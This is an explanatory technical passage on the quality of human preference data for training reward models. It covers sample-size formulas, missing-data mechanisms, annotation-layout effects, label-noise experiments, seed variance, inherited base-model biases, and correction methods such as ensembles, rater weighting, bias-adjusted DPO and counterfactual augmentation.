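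The rule for combining judgments can matter as much as the filter. The two experts in MultiPref disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so a rule has to decide about half of their joint verdicts. Jha tried several rules on the whole dataset. Experts and crowd workers picked opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs when a split within a group counted as a tie. That rose to 29.8% when a split went to response A if either person had chosen it, and otherwise to B. The 9.2% from unanimous pairs doesn't depend on these rules, but it covers only the easier 27.6% of the data.

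### How many judgments are enough?

A dataset can also simply be too small. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of judgments needed to detect that people prefer one chatbot to another. If a share $p$ of them prefer the better one, a test at the 5% significance level has a 90% chance of detecting the difference with about

$$n=\frac{2.63}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

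| Share who prefer the better chatbot | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 70% | 66 |

Lee examined 34 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 judgments, not counting ties. In six pairs (17.6%), the vote was within ten points of even, and a typical one of these needed about 506 judgments to establish a winner. Such close pairs made up 14% of a dataset of generated images and 41% of one of computer code. A study that finds no winner may therefore just have collected too few judgments.

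Lee concludes that curated benchmarks produce larger margins than open-ended ones, but the figures are mixed. Votes varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench, which should make differences easier to detect in MT-Bench. However, the median margin was smaller in MT-Bench (28.5 points) than in Chatbot Arena (32.1 points).

The number of judgments needed depends on how ties are counted. For one of the closer contests, the estimate rose from 186 with ties dropped to 300 with ties split into half-votes, and to 385 with every tie counted against the same model. (These numbers are about a quarter higher than the formula gives for the reported margins, but the proportions match.) Part of the rise from splitting is artificial, because the formula treats a half-vote as if it varied as much as a full one. In the 40–20–40 example, dropping ties requires 95 untied votes,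 or about 158 judgments including ties. With half-votes, the formula gives 263, but correcting the variance reduces this to 158.

Lee's formula applies to whole chatbots, whose votes come from many prompts. In the sample, over 99.9% of the combinations of model pair and prompt had only one judgment. A company would need about 263 people to judge a pair of responses to establish that 60% of people prefer one of them. With the usual five raters, the majority would pick the less popular response 32% of the time. Developers can't afford hundreds of raters per pair, so they rely on the reward model to combine evidence from similar pairs. More judgments per pair also don't fill the other gaps, since judgments from 263 crowd workers don't show what experts prefer.

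### Missing by chance or because the case was hard

The damage from missing judgments depends on why they are missing. Statisticians call data *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the judgments, as when a server fails. Data are *missing at random* if the gaps depend only on information the team recorded, such as prompt length. They are *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on what the judgment would have been, even among cases with the same recorded information.

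Suppose a team has 1,000 pairs. On half of them, 90% of people prefer the better response, and on the harder half, 60% do.

| Missing pairs | Pairs left | Average share who prefer the better response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 75% |
| 400 at random | 600 | 75% |
| 400 hard ones | 600 | 85% |

The last two datasets are the same size, but people appear to agree much more in the second. If all the hard pairs had long prompts and the team recorded prompt length, it could count each of the 100 remaining hard pairs five times and recover the 75%. That works only if those 100 resemble the missing 400. If raters skipped the pairs on which they had no preference, the pairs they answered don't represent the ones they skipped.

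When a team drops ties, whether a judgment is missing probably depends on the judgment itself. In Lee's data, the median tie rate was 11.4% across all 34 pairs of models but 21.1% among the closest contests. Skipped tasks may be similar. Under 10% of the samples in HelpSteer2-Preference had fewer than three usable judgments, because annotators couldn't rate the task or found both responses invalid. Deleting disagreements also removes data based on the judgments themselves, but the company has those judgments and can train a second reward model that includes them.

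The only direct remedy for judgments that nobody made is to collect some of them. The team in the example could choose 50 of the 400 skipped pairs at random and pay new raters to judge them, with a tie option. If 60% of the votes on those pairs favoured the better response, counting each sampled pair eight times would bring the overall average back to 75%.

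## How data errors reach trained reward models, and how to correct them

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, so it relies on patterns in the text that predict people's preferences. Errors in the data change its scores mainly when they follow such a pattern, as they do when the format used to collect preferences makes people favour numbered lists. Random slips mostly don't follow a pattern in the text, so they have less effect on the scores.

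### Five versions of one labelling screen

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of a labelling task and then trained models on the resulting labels. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of the task. Each person judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and three people judged each of the 3,000 tweets in every version.

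| Version | Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

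The researchers used each version's labels for 2,250 tweets to train a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, and tested it on the other 750. The next table gives Krippendorff's alpha between versions, first for the majority labels and then for the classifiers' predictions:

| Versions compared | Labels | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language, A with another | 0.63–0.66 | 0.68–0.75 |
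| Offensive language, any two of B to E | 0.70–0.74 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Hate speech, A with another | 0.48–0.60 | 0.78–0.84 |
| Hate speech, any two of B to E | 0.48–0.58 | 0.75–0.81 |

In every row, the models agreed with each other more than the labels they were trained on did. To see why, suppose 60% of people would call a certain kind of tweet offensive. Two panels of three people, using the same screen, will reach the same majority verdict on one of these tweets only 54% of the time. But if the training data contain 500 such tweets with three labels each, the share of "offensive" labels will be within about 2.5 points of 60% in nearly every sample, so two classifiers will both learn to answer "offensive".

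If the single-screen version lowers that share to 45%, the classifier trained on it will learn the opposite answer, and training on more tweets won't correct the error. This would explain why, for offensive language, version A's average agreement was lower than the others' by 0.08 in the labels and by 0.16 in the predictions. A format effect that varied from tweet to tweet but was unrelated to the text would mostly disappear in training, along with the noise.

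### The missing second group

Kern and colleagues didn't give any version to a second group and train another model on that group's labels, so it is unclear how well two models from the same version would agree. If two version A models also agreed at only 0.7, their low agreement with models from other versions would come from noisy labels or an unstable model, not from a different standard for what counts as offensive.

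Some of the results suggest noise. If version A's raters had consistently applied their own standard, a model trained on their labels should have predicted their other labels better than models trained on other versions' labels. Kern and colleagues found no such advantage for any version, unlike Bansal and colleagues, whose reward models did better when the evaluation matched their training format. Version A doesn't stand out in the hate speech results either.

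The single screen may also have made people less likely to label tweets offensive. Kern and colleagues suggest that some people ticked only the first box that applied, "hate speech". They regret not including a sixth version with the boxes in reverse order. A uniform shift of this kind changes a classifier's yes-or-no answers but not how it ranks tweets. The differences between training versions were indeed smaller on a measure that depends only on that ranking.

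These models are classifiers, not reward models. A reward model trained on pairs learns only from differences between two responses, so a uniform shift would cancel out. The study is good evidence that screen layout can change a trained model's output, but we can't tell from it how much of a format effect would remain in RLHF.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu, who ran the choice-blindness experiment described earlier, also tested how much random label error a reward model can tolerate. Wu took 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF and reversed 0% to 50% of the labels at random. Wu then trained reward models from DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) on these pairs and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

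The Bradley-Terry model predicts what should happen. If a share $p$ of people prefer A and a team flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the share of labels that favour A becomes

$$\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

This moves towards 50% as $\varepsilon$ grows but doesn't cross it until more than half the labels are wrong. The score gap shrinks while its direction stays the same. The last column gives Wu's results for DeBERTa:

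| Labels flipped | Predicted gap when 70% prefer A | Predicted gap when 90% prefer A | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 2.20 | – |
| 10% | 0.66 | 1.52 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.49 | 1.05 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 17.4 points |

Wu estimates that the average gap between the preferred and rejected responses halves when 16.3% of labels are wrong for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The DeBERTa figure fits the formula, under which the gap should halve by the time 25% of labels are wrong. Gemma's later halving must have another cause, perhaps that Wu trained it for only one pass through the data.

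The smaller gap does less damage than Wu's phrase "halving the reward signal" suggests, because doubling every score would restore the gap without changing any ranking. In RLHF, halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The loss of accuracy is larger than it looks. The clean DeBERTa model was right on about 67% of test pairs, so losing 4.5 points removes about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similarly gradual decline for a training method designed to tolerate noise, from 66.2% accuracy to 58.8% across five rates of random label flips.

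The reward models relied more on length as label errors increased. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Random errors favour neither long nor short answers, so the preference for longer ones came from the model or was already in the data. Noise can therefore make an existing bias more prominent by weakening everything else the model learns.

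Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the closest pairs or the clearest ones. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, and DeBERTa changed its preference on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact, and DeBERTa changed its preference on 23%.

This is surprising, because labels on close pairs are already nearly random. Reversing a 55% preference changes the best-fitting gap by only 0.4, but reversing a 95% preference changes it by 5.9. The result needs replication before a company decides where to spend its checking budget. Wu also reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas raters with no opinion would get only about half of them wrong. Real mistakes on close pairs should therefore do less harm than this experiment suggests.

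### Same data, different reward models

Two reward models can disagree even when they learn from the same judgments, because training starts from random numbers and shuffles the data. *Helping or Herding?* measured this with T5 language models of three sizes. It pretrained five models at each size, changing only the random seed, then turned each into a reward model five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task at each size. For each task, all the models learned from the same human preferences about summaries or helpful answers.

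On ordinary test data, the accuracy of the 25 models typically varied by less than a point. Yet they often picked different winners when choosing among new responses:

| Responses to choose from | Only the reward-training seed differs | The pretraining seed differs too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10–14% picked differently | 19–22% |
| 16 | 30–45% | 55–61% |

Larger models did not agree better. The T5 models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to current reward models. Seeds also matter most for hard cases in newer measurements, however. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), benchmark scores varied by about 0.011 across five seeds overall, and by 0.072 in a category that requires subtle distinctions.

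Wu found that with 10% of the labels flipped, the reward model's preference changed on 11.3% of test pairs. In *Helping or Herding?*, changing only the seed changed the preference on about the same share of pairs, so much of the change Wu found may not come from the flipped labels.

Differences between base models add a more systematic kind of disagreement between reward models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about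 achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher.

The researchers then trained their own pairs of models with identical data and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing. More data made the final gap smaller, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but that wasn't enough when they used Qwen, a third family of base models. A large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons in two models that another team trained with a method that preserves more of the base model.

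One-word answers are rare in preference data, so reward models' scores for them may depend little on the human judgments and mostly on the base model. The differences could be smaller for ordinary answers. Christian and colleagues also compared whole model families, which differ in much more than their random seeds.

A study of format effects therefore needs three comparisons, all with the same base model:

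| How the two reward models differ | What their disagreement includes |
|---|---|
| Seed only | Randomness in training |
| New raters, same format | The above, plus rater noise and differences between the groups |
| New raters, different format | All of the above, plus the format effect |

The second row matters because, as *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) explains, redrawing the training data by the same procedure is enough to produce different models. If the three disagreement rates were 12%, 18% and 21%, a study that measured only the last one would attribute all 21 percentage points to the format, when the format added only 3.

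A related case shows that this risk is realistic. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined which training problems are too hard for a model. The lists of hard problems from two training runs had an overlap score of 0.751, where 1 means identical lists. But testing one model twice gave an overlap of only 0.798, so retesting alone produced a difference about 81% as large as the apparent difference between runs.

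### Small preferences in the data, strong ones in the model

Systematic errors can look larger in a reward model than in its data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied four reward models trained on the same public collection of preferences. When only one of two responses in that collection had a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

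Researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. When that feature was structure, reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time. For jargon and for vagueness, their preferences differed from those of the majority of three human judges on more than half the pairs.

Part of the apparent exaggeration comes from how the study counts preferences. A 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a score gap of 0.18. A perfectly fitted reward model would give jargon that small bonus and pick the version with jargon every time the two answers were otherwise equal, even though its predicted probability would be only 54.4%. The bonus still matters in practice, because a policy trained on those scores could learn to use jargon everywhere.

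Raters may also have preferred answers with jargon in the original data because experts use jargon and their answers were better. Reward models could then learn to favour jargon without any rater making a mistake. When the rewriting separated jargon from expertise, people no longer favoured it, but the reward models still did.

*Helping or Herding?* reports another case where the problem isn't visible in the training data. In its helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers used a list format. After reinforcement learning with three of the five reward models, roughly half of the outputs did. A chatbot's overuse of lists is therefore weak evidence that its raters liked them too much.

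### Averaging several reward models

An *ensemble* averages the scores of several reward models, which reduces the effect of random seeds just as a panel reduces rater noise. *Helping or Herding?* used reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries and measured how often a larger reward model preferred the result to an ordinary summary. The rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that differed only in their reward-training seeds, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members also had different pretraining seeds.

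But the ensemble also began producing lists in about half of its answers, because its members shared that tendency. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that maximizes the members' average score, which includes any bias they share.

Another approach, from *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, penalizes changes to the policy more heavily where the reward models in the ensemble disagree more. In a made-up example with three possible responses, this reduced the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. Some of this safety comes from changing the policy less, since the paper's proof compares an ordinary policy with one that has at most as much freedom to change. The method also can't detect errors that all the reward models share, because those errors produce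 no disagreement.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Other corrections change how the reward model learns from each rater. The simplest fits a separate noise level $\beta$ to each rater, as Ghosal and colleagues did for each type of feedback. A low $\beta$ means the rater's choices are noisier, and those choices then have little influence on the scores. The gain can be large. If errors are independent, the ideal weight for a rater who is right with probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. This gives 2.20 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters.

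The accuracy of rater weights depends on how well we can identify careless raters. Most methods estimate carelessness from how poorly a rater's choices fit the shared scores. Suppose 30% of raters always prefer the shorter answer and 70% always prefer the longer one. The scores will follow the majority, and the minority will look worse than random even though they never make a mistake. A model that allowed negative weights would count their votes for shorter answers as votes for longer ones.

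Estimating reliability from repeated questions avoids this, since the minority would repeat their answers. But it can't detect a rater who consistently misunderstands the question. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend excluding or downweighting answers from people with no preference, but fixing the question when raters misread it.

Filtering is a cruder kind of weighting where each judgment counts fully or not at all. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that a reward model trained only on the more robust pairs in HH-RLHF led to better RLHF results than one trained on the full dataset. This makes sense if the excluded pairs are mostly mistakes. But a bias that follows a simple pattern, such as a preference for long answers, is easy to learn, so a filter that keeps easily learned pairs may keep the bias too.

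A team with several judgments per pair can also preserve the disagreement by training on vote shares. If seven people in ten prefer A, vote shares lead to a score gap of 0.85, while using only the majority verdict trains the model as if everyone preferred A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares both approaches with a model that predicts each response's average score and how widely opinions of it vary. Votes alone can't determine both numbers, because a larger gap with more varied opinions can produce the same split as a smaller gap with less varied ones. The paper therefore supplements the votes with what it calls anchor data.

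### Subtracting a bias that raters share

Reliability weights assume that raters differ in how noisy they are. If everyone favours long answers, no weighting of the same people will remove the preference. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, instead give each rater a bias towards a feature that the team names in advance. With $s$ for the score that all raters share, and $x=1$ for a response that has the feature and 0 otherwise, the log odds that rater $k$ prefers A are

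$$(s_A-s_B)+\theta_k(x_A-x_B)$$

If a high $\theta_k$ explains why long answers win, the shared score doesn't have to reward length. The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model, but a reward model could include the same term.

The researchers first tested the correction on data with known biases. They signed each answer with a name associated with women or men and with Black or white Americans, and simulated 60 raters who favoured some names. The starting model signed with a woman's name half the time. Ordinary DPO raised this to 96%, and the bias-adjusted version kept it at 55%. Across both attributes and two model sizes, the correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift. These results are a best case because the simulated raters followed exactly the formula that the method assumes.

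They also used MultiPref, with 30,847 judgments from 227 real people. For the smaller model, the results were:

| Training | Average length in tokens | Share of DPO's increase removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 385 | 0% |
| Bias-adjusted, one bias for everyone | 341 | 45% |
| Bias-adjusted, separate biases | 335 | 51% |
| R-DPO, an existing length correction | 311 | 77% |

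Removing more of the length preference isn't necessarily better, since some questions need long answers. Ferrara and colleagues therefore checked whether the trained model predicted raters' choices more accurately when two responses differed in length than when they didn't. Ordinary DPO was 13 percentage points more accurate when the lengths differed. The correction reduced this gap to 2 points or less, and R-DPO reversed it, which the researchers interpret as overcorrection. Equal accuracy is a reasonable check but doesn't prove that the right amount of length preference remains, because pairs of different lengths may be easier to judge for other reasons.

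Estimating one bias for all raters worked nearly as well as estimating 227 separate ones. The policy has no information about who is judging, so individual raters' deviations from the shared bias can't affect its behaviour. A company can therefore make this correction without rater identifiers, although it needs them to identify raters with unusual tastes.

The correction fails for any feature the team doesn't name. When the researchers named only one of the two attributes in the signatures, the other bias stayed in the policy. They also report no loss in judged quality. But in the length experiment their judge was a reward model that tended to score longer answers higher, so that test can't show whether quality fell.

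### What preference data can't fix

Even with unlimited data, the choices determine the raters' biases only relative to each other. Adding a constant to everyone's bias and subtracting it from the value of the feature in the shared score leaves every probability unchanged. Here is an example with two raters and pairs of responses that differ only in length:

| Value of length in the shared score | First rater's bias | Second rater's bias | How often each picks the longer response |
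|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 82% and 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 82% and 62% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 82% and 62% |

The data show that the first rater likes length more than the second does, by exactly 1.0, but not whether length is a real virtue that the second rater undervalues or a distraction that appeals to both. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity left in the biases if shared comparisons link all the raters and exactly one response in each linking pair has the feature.

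Something outside the data has to settle the question. By default, the method keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model, which preserves any bias that model had. A team can instead choose a target, such as equal use of men's and women's names. Ferrara and colleagues suggest a third option, a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased. Such people could plausibly be found for names, but it is unclear who they would be for length.

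### One score for several formats

The same idea applies to formats. The section on rankings and critiques gave each format its own term for a feature such as numbered lists, but only for choices. A team could also train one reward model on ratings and choices together, with a shared score $s$ and a separate *response function* for each format, which describes how the score turns into an answer. The function for choices would stay the same, and the expected rating of response $j$ by rater $k$ would be

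$$a_k+b_k s_j+\gamma_R x_j$$

$a_k$ is the rater's leniency, $b_k$ is the rater's use of the scale, and $\gamma_R$ is the extra credit that numbered lists receive in ratings. Training would minimise the losses for both kinds of data at once. Nobody appears to have tested this on human judgments of AI responses, so its benefit is unknown.

Even with such a model, the team could learn only the difference between the two formats' list effects, so it would need an outside criterion to decide which format to correct.

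The separate functions also have to be simple. If each could depend arbitrarily on the whole text, the model could fit all the ratings and choices without a shared score.

### Adding examples that punish the feature

*Counterfactual data augmentation* corrects a bias by adding training pairs in which only the rejected response has the suspect feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs where neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected one to include it. They kept the original preference labels and trained the reward model further on these new pairs, along with some ordinary ones.

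The results, as the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with the human majority, were:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Agreeing too readily with the user | +3.8 points |
| Lists and similar structure | +4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The method assumes that the feature is bad, which the preference data don't establish. That worked for vagueness and jargon, which the models had scored much more favorably than people did. For structure, the original reward models had matched people's preferences, and the extra training made them favor it less than people do.

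A team could reduce this risk by first asking people about each feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgments on each of 100 rewritten pairs per feature. With that many pairs, the share on which people favour the feature has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. This is precise enough to tell whether a reward model that picks lists 90% of the time departs from its users' preferences, but not to tune the correction finely.
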